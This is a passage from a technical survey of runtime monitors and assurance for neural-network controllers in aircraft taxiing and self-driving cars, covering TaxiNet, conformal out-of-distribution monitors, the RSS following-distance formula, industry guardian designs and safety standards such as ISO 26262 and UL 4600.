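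*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes flight simulator tests of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network, without a monitor. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Runs could start up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres, and it then had to stay there until the run ended at thirty seconds. In more than 4,000 runs with varying weather and daylight, the aircraft succeeded in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, it always met the requirement, so the estimates had caused the failures.

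The aircraft's performance depended strongly on the time of day. It did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, because its own shadow enters the camera image shortly after noon and then moves across it. The fluctuations disappeared when shadows were switched off in the simulator.

This suggests why a network trained only on afternoon images can fail at other hours. Training reduces the network's errors on its training images but does not constrain what it does with very different ones. The shadow is nearly always there in clear afternoon images, so the network may come to use it as a clue to the aircraft's position, and that clue is missing at noon. A network trained only on morning images can fail when the shadow appears, since it has never had to ignore it.

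Retraining TaxiNet on more varied images helped. The best version met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues trained it on a new set of images that over-represented the start of the runway and a place where a crossing runway hides the markings. It did worse than other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The researchers call the 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment.

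### Monitors that measure position

The Collins team accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without it:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time to work out how far it has moved sideways. This is the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and its estimate can also reset the GPS position.
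- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position off by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover a short gap but not a long taxi.

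A monitor selector continually picks the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. The contingency manager combines that estimate with stored braking data and a runway database to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It applies the test for a recoverable state to the runway, using both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked.

A hypothetical example shows why the prediction matters. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and must stay within 6 metres of the line. Stopping takes 12.5 metres, during which it drifts 2.2 metres sideways. If the position estimate may be wrong by 1 metre, the contingency manager must command a halt by the time the estimated offset reaches 2.8 metres. At half the speed the drift is only about 0.5 metres, so the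 halt can wait until 4.5 metres. (A real calculation must also allow for the delay before braking and for any further turn by the aircraft.)

Slowing down early gives the network more time to recover and the monitor more time to reduce its uncertainty. Without the slow command, the aircraft would more often stop on the runway, where it could block other traffic. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a goal, along with keeping the aircraft on the runway.

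GPS may be accurate enough for the monitor but not for steering the aircraft in place of the network. An error of 2 metres may be tolerable for keeping the wheels on the pavement, but it is too large for following the centreline to within 1.5 metres. GPS may also drop out, and the inertial monitor is then good enough for an orderly stop but not for the rest of the taxi.

The three monitors are not fully independent of the network. Both the network and the vision monitor can fail when the centreline markings are hidden, so protection at a runway crossing may depend on GPS.

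To test the design, the Collins team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no failure rates, so they show that the mechanism can work against a badly wrong network, but not what share of failures it would catch. The best evidence of how often a monitor might miss a failure comes from a separate experiment at Stanford, which used a different kind of monitor.

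### Monitors that look for unfamiliar images

The Collins design has a fourth monitor, which checks whether the camera image is representative of the network's training data. It does not measure where the aircraft is. Cofer uses it to let the aircraft resume after a temporary command to slow or halt.

A position monitor supports a deductive argument. If the monitor's error stays below a stated limit and the brakes perform as assumed, the aircraft stays on the runway even when the network's output is random. Engineers still have to justify the limit, but they can do so by analyzing GPS and the brakes, without analyzing the network.

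No comparable argument exists for unfamiliar images, because a network's accuracy doesn't depend only on how closely an image resembles the training data. TaxiNet sometimes failed even at favourable times of day, and a network may handle an unfamiliar image well. Engineers therefore have to measure, on a sample of runs, how well unfamiliarity predicts errors, so the resulting guarantee is statistical.

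Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, worked out such a guarantee for a simulated taxiing aircraft. They trained the aircraft's network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run.

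Their monitor uses an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned from the same clear mornings, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and the size of its error serves as an unfamiliarity score. The score has no natural threshold, so the researchers calibrated it:

1. They recorded runs in which the true position was known. In each run where the network failed, they noted the score at the first moment its estimate was wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres.
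2. In operation, the monitor compares the current score with these recorded scores.
3. It raises the alarm unless the current score is lower than nearly all of them. The aircraft then brakes to a stop, which requires no camera.

If a new failure arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so it will rarely be among the lowest. The researchers prove that

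P(no alarm in time, given that the network fails) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + V.

Here δ is the chosen risk tolerance, N is the number of recorded failures, and V measures how much conditions have changed since calibration. Counting only the first failure in each run avoids treating thousands of similar images from that run as independent evidence.

With 49 recorded failures, a δ of 0.08 and unchanged conditions, the bound is 0.10. No choice of δ could bring it below 0.02, and a bound of one missed failure in 1,000 would require about 1,000 recorded failures. The network's complexity does not affect these numbers.

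Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero with a bound as low as 5%. With a 10% bound, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed.

V is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the researchers collect the calibration runs with the same controller and a monitor that knows the true position. Otherwise, nobody can bound V tightly without further assumptions. For example, if a monitor was calibrated in rain and snow, its miss rate in fog is unknown. The same limit applies to a detector of unfamiliar conditions, whose guarantee holds only in conditions similar to those it was calibrated in.

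The Collins team's limited use of the fourth monitor is therefore sensible. If that monitor wrongly classifies an image as familiar, the aircraft may speed up too soon, but the position monitors can still stop it.

Other monitors check the network's internals. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet with a guard that checks each image against rules mined from the network's behaviour and aborts the taxi after several failed checks in a row. If the guard wrongly rejected 5% of good images, each independently of the others, about one image in 8,000 would start a run of three rejections. But successive images from a moving aircraft look much alike, so the guard's mistakes will tend to come in runs and cause more needless aborts than this estimate suggests.

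### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Rushby's runtime certification checks the assumptions of an assurance case while the machine runs. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes a way to combine such checks into one measure of confidence. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. The researchers proved the vehicle safe in a mathematical model, assuming, among other things, that it responds to commands as modelled, that its distance estimates have bounded errors and that it misses no obstacles.

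Which assumptions matter depends on the situation. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, a missed obstacle matters, but errors in the distance to a detected obstacle do not. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore write these dependencies as a logical formula and use it to combine the monitors' confidence. The result is meant to be a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

Multiplying the confidence in each assumption can give the wrong overall confidence, because murky water can make several assumptions fail together. The proposal was a position paper, and its case studies were not yet finished.

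### The assurance case

The top claim for the Collins demonstration is that the network does not cause the aircraft to violate its safety requirements. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a similar taxiing system by working backwards from an accident in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Before this happens, the aircraft exceeds its allowed distance from the centreline. Two of the possible causes are a controller that steers away unnecessarily and centreline markings that are not visible to the camera.

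The case then has to show that the monitors break this chain. Cofer's version supports this with four claims: the system has a runtime assurance architecture; its monitors are diverse and the selector chooses among them; the selector and contingency manager are correct; and the contingency actions avoid needless stops.

Component contracts connect these claims to the design. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee in return. The Collins team described the system in AADL, a language for modelling architectures, and used a tool called AGREE to check the contracts. In simplified, hypothetical form, they might look like this:

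| Component | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| GPS monitor | Velocity error is below a stated limit | Position error is no larger than reported |
| Monitor selector | At least one monitor is working, and reported errors are correct | Passes on the estimate with the smallest error |
| Contingency manager | The position error is as reported, and brakes and steering stay within known limits | Commands a halt while the aircraft can still stop on the runway |
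| Neural network | Nothing | Nothing |

The tool checks that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a stated fact about the environment, and that the guarantees together imply the top claim. Leaving the network's row empty also avoids the hard problem of verifying the network without a specification. Such networks typically learn from labelled data without any formal requirements, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath explain in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

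The evidence is at the bottom of the argument. The Collins team generated code for the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the code meets those specifications. Engineers have to measure the GPS error and the braking distance, because proofs cannot establish them. A program called Resolute assembles the argument from the architecture model. Cofer (2022), describing its use in a security project, explains that the argument changes with the model and that a design change can leave a claim without support.

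The weakest assumption in the hypothetical contracts is that reported errors are correct. If the GPS monitor is 5 metres off but reports an error of half a metre, a correct selector will choose its estimate over a better one from the camera. The specification would then be at fault, as it was in the Airbus dive near Learmonth.

### What aviation authorities accept

Civil aviation software must meet its requirements and do nothing else. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers derive tests from the requirements and look for code that those tests never run, since it might do something the requirements don't call for. This works poorly for a neural network. Cofer points out that nothing in its code can be traced to a requirement, so running all of it in tests does not rule out unintended behavior.

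ASTM F3269, a standard from the organisation formerly called the American Society for Testing and Materials, offers a way around this for drones. Its first version, from 2017, describes how to use monitoring to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains a "complex function", such as a neural network. The Collins team based its design on that version. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2017 version and its 2021 successor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance, and runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

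According to Cofer, the standard's developers hoped the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would let manufacturers change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. The CARLA experiment is a reason for caution about such changes when engineers measured the monitor's coverage with the old network.

Military authorities have a similar problem. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examine a neural flight controller against MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. They judge such controllers difficult or impossible to certify under those criteria because they are complex and may keep learning in service. They therefore apply assurance arguments to a controller behind a safety filter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes such a filter, which changes any command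 that would break a geofence or risk a collision. As a further backup, a separate module can hand control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft breaks other limits. The US Air Force has also issued guidance, covering all its aircraft, on applying the handbook's software criteria to AI.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI step by step, and treats networks fixed before entering service separately from those that keep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set objectives for data collection, the learning process and risk mitigation, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed proposals for trustworthy AI. Under the European approach, a runtime monitor can help with risk mitigation, but the developer still has to account for how the network was trained.

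## Safe-distance rules and monitors in self-driving cars

Most obstacles on a road are vehicles with their own drivers, so a self-driving car's monitor needs a safety rule that includes assumptions about how other people drive. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes chips and software for driver assistance, proposed the best-known such rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car on a busy motorway can be hit by another car whatever it does. They therefore aim to guarantee that a self-driving car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide case by case what is reasonable, whereas the paper's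 model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines it in formulas with adjustable numbers.

The formulas cover five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. These rules do not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a monitor can apply them to a neural network as well as to conventional software.

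### The following distance

The simplest case is a self-driving car behind another car in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The self-driving car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the front car. To avoid a collision, it must have kept a gap of at least

d_min = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

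or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, before the rear car begins to brake.
- a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that.
- b_max is the strongest braking the front car may apply.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and they match the wall robot's threshold D(v). The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

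Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The self-driving car takes up to 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the self-driving car covers up to 10.25 metres and reaches up to 21 metres per second. From that speed it needs up to 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop, while the front car can stop in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

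The two-second rule for human drivers gives a similar distance, 40 metres at the same speed. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* presents the formula as a way for a car to calculate the distance that drivers estimate with that rule.

A monitor enforcing the rule continuously compares the actual gap with d_min. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within the response time, at b_min or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It may not set off again while the gap is too small. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues use the same distance to trigger the backup controller in a runtime assurance design. The backup can stop the car in its lane or move it to the emergency lane before stopping.

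### How the assumed braking changes the distance

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time, except in the last row:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Self-driving car brakes at 6 or more, not 4 | 22.0 m |
| Self-driving car brakes at 3 or more | 58.8 m |
| Front car may brake at 10, not 8 | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
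| Response takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the safest assumption, that the front car could stop instantly, because traffic could not flow normally under it. A lower b_max allows shorter gaps, but the front car may brake harder than assumed. If the self-driving car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the self-driving car can hit it at up to 6.3 metres per second.

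Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers because the choice determines what drivers may assume about one another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumptions such models must make about other road users but does not set the values.

The formula's proof also assumes that b_min is lower than b_max, so that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. This may be false behind a heavy lorry. If the car brakes at 8 or more and the lorry at 4 at most, the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 20 metres per second. But the car closes in by up to 1.9 metres before its stronger brakes take effect, so a gap of 1 metre would end in a collision. An engineer who adjusts b_max to the vehicle in front must check the gap throughout the manoeuvre, not just at the end.

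### What the proof covers

The proof uses the same kind of induction as the numbered argument. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap shrinks to d_min, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

When several cars are nearby, the self-driving car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This works because the rule for following other cars never requires a car to speed up. If it also required a car to accelerate away from another approaching fast from behind, that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

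*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the rule for driving along a lane do not collide. It then translates the proven model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

If every road user follows the RSS rules, there are no accidents in the model. If only the self-driving car follows them, it still never hits the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. Both results also assume that the self-driving car brakes as the rules require, responds in time, and knows where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving.

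The response time ρ has to include the vehicle's delay in responding to a command as well as the software's processing time. The vehicle that Forrai and colleagues modelled took 0.3 seconds to begin responding, and at 50 kilometres per hour it covers 4.2 metres in that time.

Perception is a harder problem, because a monitor cannot keep its distance from a car it has not detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose separate sensing subsystems, with at least two able to detect any object. They argue that developers can validate sensing on recorded data, because the car's own decisions have little effect on what the sensors see, and that extra synthetic data can make up for the effect there is. The delivery robot whose sensors missed more people once its new planner passed parked vans more closely is a reason for doubt. (Certified Control, in which the planner must give the monitor evidence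 it can check, is another approach to perception.)

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers a target of ten million hours between dangerous sensing failures. Driving for that long at 30 miles per hour would cover 300 million miles (the paper prints 30 billion). The paper proposes combining independent subsystems, each with about 10,000 hours between failures, which is a little more than driving two hours a day for ten years. This reduces the driving needed only if the subsystems fail independently, which engineers could not assume at Sizewell B.

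Not every perception error causes a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which Mobileye engineers co-wrote, combines perception errors with data on how often critical situations arise on German motorways. It finds that achieving a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 0.00001.

### Objections to RSS

Because RSS defines who is at fault, some people suspected that Mobileye wanted to avoid paying for accidents. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports that Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, replied that the purpose was to settle what "safety" means and whether a self-driving car can guarantee it. He said that without such a model, these cars would remain a science project. His explanation of the purpose is reasonable, but Mobileye could still benefit from a definition of fault that it wrote itself.

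*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody could derive the consequences of Mobileye's rules because the company wrote them as equations of motion without formalising them in logic. It offers a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* later answered part of this criticism by formalising the rule for driving along a lane.

RSS can also be inflexible when a monitor enforces it only by braking. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares such a monitor in simulation with a design that can switch between several driving channels. The RSS monitor left the car stuck in every test where an object stayed in front of it. It also had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the three-channel version of the switching design braked this hard in only one of the tests, at speeds above 10 metres per second. Mobileye generally answers complaints about excessive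 caution by saying that better parameters can make the car more agile. Better parameters would help with harsh braking, but they can't get a car around a parked van if its monitor can only brake, because the planner has to find a route around the van and the monitor has to allow it.

### How Mobileye, NVIDIA and Waymo check a learned planner

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's current design as a mixture of end-to-end learning and purpose-built components. RSS is one of its conventional calculations. In another part, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, the primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's prediction instead.

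Mobileye chose this design over a majority vote because three systems may draw the lane in three slightly different places, leaving no majority. Mobileye states a theorem that the design is still as reliable as a vote, with a combined error of the order of ε² if each system fails independently with probability at most ε. The design fails if the primary is wrong and the guardian misses it, or if the car uses the fallback and the fallback is wrong. The car uses the fallback only when the primary has failed or the guardian has wrongly rejected it. At least two of the three systems must therefore fail, which has a probability of about 3ε². If ε is one in 1,000, that is three in a million.

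The error is much larger if some scenes are hard for all three systems. With the hard demands of the Sizewell example, it would be about 280 in a million, even though each system still fails only once in 1,000. Using different sensors can reduce these shared failures but may not eliminate them. Heavy spray, for example, can affect cameras and LiDAR at the same time.

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes NVIDIA's system in the Mercedes CLA as an end-to-end network running in parallel with a classical safety stack (a complete set of driving software). TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler classical stack when confidence is low.

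If that confidence comes from the network itself, the monitor has the bypass that Wan and colleagues warn about, because a network can be confident and wrong. NVIDIA also describes a layer of deterministic, rule-based guardrails with its own world-model perception. That layer could catch a confident mistake, but the company's descriptions do not include the rule the evaluator uses to choose. The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Its score covers the whole car's passenger protection and driver assistance, so it doesn't measure how many of the network's errors the classical stack prevents.

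Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a learned planner and a separate validation layer in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that this layer verifies the trajectories the planner generates. But the safety checks rely on signals and structured descriptions of objects and roads that come from the same design that produces the trajectories. If perception misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the validation layer may lack that information.

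The companies disclose only part of what an assessor would need to judge independence:

| | Mobileye | NVIDIA in Mercedes cars | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and LiDAR in redundant subsystems | Several types, but unclear which stack uses which | Planning and validation share perception outputs |
| Computer | Unclear whether the three systems share one | Redundant in the new S-Class, but unclear how the stacks are divided | Backup computer, but no details for the validation layer |
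| Software | Separate primary, guardian and fallback roles | Separate learned and classical stacks | Separate validation layer with signals from the planning model |
| Team | Unclear | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Soares gives the details of the S-Class in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. Fox News describes Waymo's backup computer, along with secondary braking and steering that have their own hardware. Such backups let the car stop after a component fails, but they will carry out whatever plan they receive, even a bad one.

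Forrai and colleagues also describe Baidu's Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system that monitors the vehicle for anomalies and diagnoses faults, which is closer to checking components than to judging a planner's decisions. They analyse handovers from self-driving cars to their test drivers, and find that the drivers initiated 89% of them and the cars 11%. Some of those drivers were merely being cautious, so the 89% doesn't measure how many dangers the cars missed, but it shows how much testing still relied on human monitors.

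### The case for relying on the network

Some developers, most famously Tesla, put most of their effort into one network that turns sensor data into driving. NVIDIA, which also sells classical safety software, says in its safety report that this end-to-end approach avoids overcomplicated pipelines. In a conventional pipeline, perception gives the planner a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner cannot use a clue that the list leaves out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, but a single network can learn to use it. A rule-based monitor that works from the list has less information than the network, so when the two disagree, the network may be right.

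Distance rules also leave out many dangers. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane past it. A monitor that checks only distances would allow the car to drive past. Waymo's language and vision model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around. Improving the planner may therefore prevent accidents that no distance monitor would.

Developers who rely on driving and simulation can also point out that road evidence has become much easier to collect. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that it could never be enough. They put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and wanted self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer. They estimated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. The 95% standard used for the delivery robot would raise that to 90 billion, but showing that a car matches the human fatality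 rate would take only 90 million miles by the same standard. By December 2025, Waymo had reported well over 100 million miles without a driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had.

That is strong evidence for the whole car's safety, but Waymo's cars include the validation layer, so it isn't evidence that a network would do as well alone. The record also covers more than one version of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the count after even a one-line change to the planner, which seems too strict for a small change.

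Mobileye also argues that a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate very accurately may still fail to predict its successor's. If the new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction, because the old planner never caused it. Waymo uses recorded driving to improve its networks and simulation to test them, but maintains that no amount of simulation can replace fully autonomous driving on real roads.

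In its material on driving AI, Mobileye adds that large datasets contain too few rare events, and points to data from a public tracker of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Mobileye competes with Tesla, so its reading of the data is not neutral. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue, without relying on Tesla's figures, that human accident statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat the average while still taking risks that a careful driver would avoid. They accept human-level statistics as a minimum but also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risk and to be open about which risks they consider unreasonable.

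### Needless braking

A planner's developers have good reason to dislike a monitor that brakes when nothing is wrong, because needless braking can cause a crash. Suppose a monitor needlessly brakes a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second, slowing it at 8 metres per second squared so that it stops in 25 metres. A human driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed takes a second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and hits the stationary car at 10 metres per second.

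Under the RSS following rule, the driver behind was too close and is responsible. A guarantee that covers only accidents that are the car's fault can therefore exclude an accident that its monitor caused.

False alarms matter relatively more as planners improve. Suppose a monitor brakes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a crash. The monitor then causes one crash per million hours. If the planner alone would crash once every 100,000 hours, the monitor can prevent up to ten crashes per million hours and is well worth having. With a planner that would crash only once every 10 million hours, the monitor can prevent at most 0.1 crashes per million hours, so it does more harm than good. A developer would be right to leave this monitor out if the network were already that safe, but would first need evidence of that safety, which is very hard to get.

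In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević trace many false alarms to the monitor's perception, which is simpler and less precise than the planner's. The monitor may draw a larger area around each obstacle, so a path that is safe in the planner's more exact picture can enter an area the monitor marks as blocked.

To prevent false alarms, Mehmed and colleagues send the monitor's map of free space to the planner before it plans. The planner uses only the space that both maps show as free, so the monitor should not reject the resulting path when both are working correctly. If the monitor is faulty and wrongly marks an obstacle as free space, the planner's own map still excludes that space. The researchers used a model checker, a program that searches a mathematical model for violations, to prove that false alarms do not occur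 under their assumptions. The planner may have to take a less comfortable path. In their example, it moves to the far left lane because the combined map shows the other three as blocked.

The choice of sensors involves a similar tradeoff. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Shashua's calculation, presented at a trade show in 2025, that unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can make the car brake. Primary-Guardian-Fallback is meant to avoid this increase.

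A fallback can also make the ride smoother. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation with and without a rule-based layer that rejected paths that left the road, overlapped other vehicles' predicted positions or required impossible steering. With the layer, collisions fell by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The layer can reduce uncomfortable braking because an immature planner often brakes badly itself, so the reduction would be smaller with a smoother planner. With the layer, collisions stayed close to zero however mature the planner was, unlike in the CARLA experiment, which was also simulated.

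### Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262

Road-vehicle standards allow a developer to use a planner that doesn't meet the strictest safety requirements if another part of the system does. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers assign each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Developing a large neural network for driving to ASIL D is beyond current methods.

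ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between redundant components, each able to satisfy it alone. They can split a D requirement into B and B or into C and A, or assign all of D to one component and leave the other at QM (ordinary quality management). The last option suits a learned planner. For the requirement "do not drive into the vehicle ahead", engineers could develop the network at QM and the monitor at D.

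Splitting an ASIL D requirement between the planner and the monitor is valid only if the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers must show that a fault in one cannot spread to the other and that no single cause can make both fail. If both use the same list of objects, the software that makes the list must meet the full ASIL D requirement. The same applies to a shared operating system. NVIDIA reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, certified its DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D. That would support sharing the operating system, but it provides little support for sharing a perception network.

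The component that switches between planner and fallback needs the same care. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires ASIL D for the switching logic and a deadline for every switch, because a correct decision can come too late to help. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that managing the handover between redundant systems adds complexity and new failure modes, which research on driving algorithms tends to neglect. Mehmed and colleagues separate their final checker from the monitor's perception to keep the part that needs ASIL D small.

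Dividing the requirement between the planner and the monitor does not help with false alarms, because the planner cannot prevent them. If an engineer rates "do not brake hard without cause" at C, the monitor has to meet C by itself.

### Hazards without a fault

A network can work exactly as designed and still make a bad decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term "nominal safety" for protection against this problem, and they point out that ISO 26262 does not provide it. Three later documents help to provide that protection.

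ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise from limited performance or foreseeable misuse when nothing has broken. It applies when a camera works but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian at dusk, whereas ISO 26262 covers faults such as a loose camera cable. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger SOTIF hazards, including conditions they have not yet encountered, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a monitor, these include conditions that defeat its sensors and conditions that make it brake needlessly. Concern about needless braking influenced the design of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

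ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components in vehicles. It covers how developers specify, collect and check training data, test the trained model, and monitor it in use. Developers still need to do this work for a learned planner that is checked by a monitor, and for any neural network the monitor uses for perception.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, one of the inventors on the doer/checker patent. The standard requires an assurance case for the whole vehicle but does not prescribe an architecture or set a pass mark for safety. Waymo uses the same general approach. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a case that explains the system, the methods used to develop it, the measures used to validate it and the results.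 UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim in the case is false. For a claim that the planner and monitor fail independently, one such indicator would be the number of near misses in which both failed to detect the same object.

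## Certified Control and the monitor that checks evidence

In traffic, finding obstacles is often harder than deciding what to do about them, and usually requires large neural networks that engineers cannot verify. A monitor that relies on the planner's networks will miss whatever they miss, but a monitor with much simpler perception may not detect enough to judge traffic.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) list three properties a monitor needs. It should be simple enough to verify, intervene whenever the planner's action is dangerous, and leave the planner alone otherwise. They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can apparently have only two of the three. Automatic emergency braking is simple and seldom interferes, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. A monitor that applies Mobileye's distance rules using the car's full perception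 system can act in time without braking needlessly, but engineers cannot verify the perception system.

In snow, for example, LiDAR beams reflect off the flakes, so a monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection will stop the car even when nothing is in its way. If the monitor brakes only when at least a tenth of the beams come back early, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks a smaller share. A program that distinguishes snowflakes from solid objects would solve both problems, but the engineers would then have to verify that program too.

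### Making the planner supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues leave this program in the planner. With each proposed action, the planner submits a certificate containing sensor readings chosen to show that the action is safe. The certificate may also include an interpretation of the readings, such as where the lane lines run. The monitor only checks whether this evidence is good enough.

Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how this worked on a one-tenth-scale race car with a LiDAR that scanned every 50 milliseconds. One cycle went as follows:

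1. The LiDAR produced a scan of more than 25,000 points.
2. The planner removed points with few neighbours, which were probably snow.
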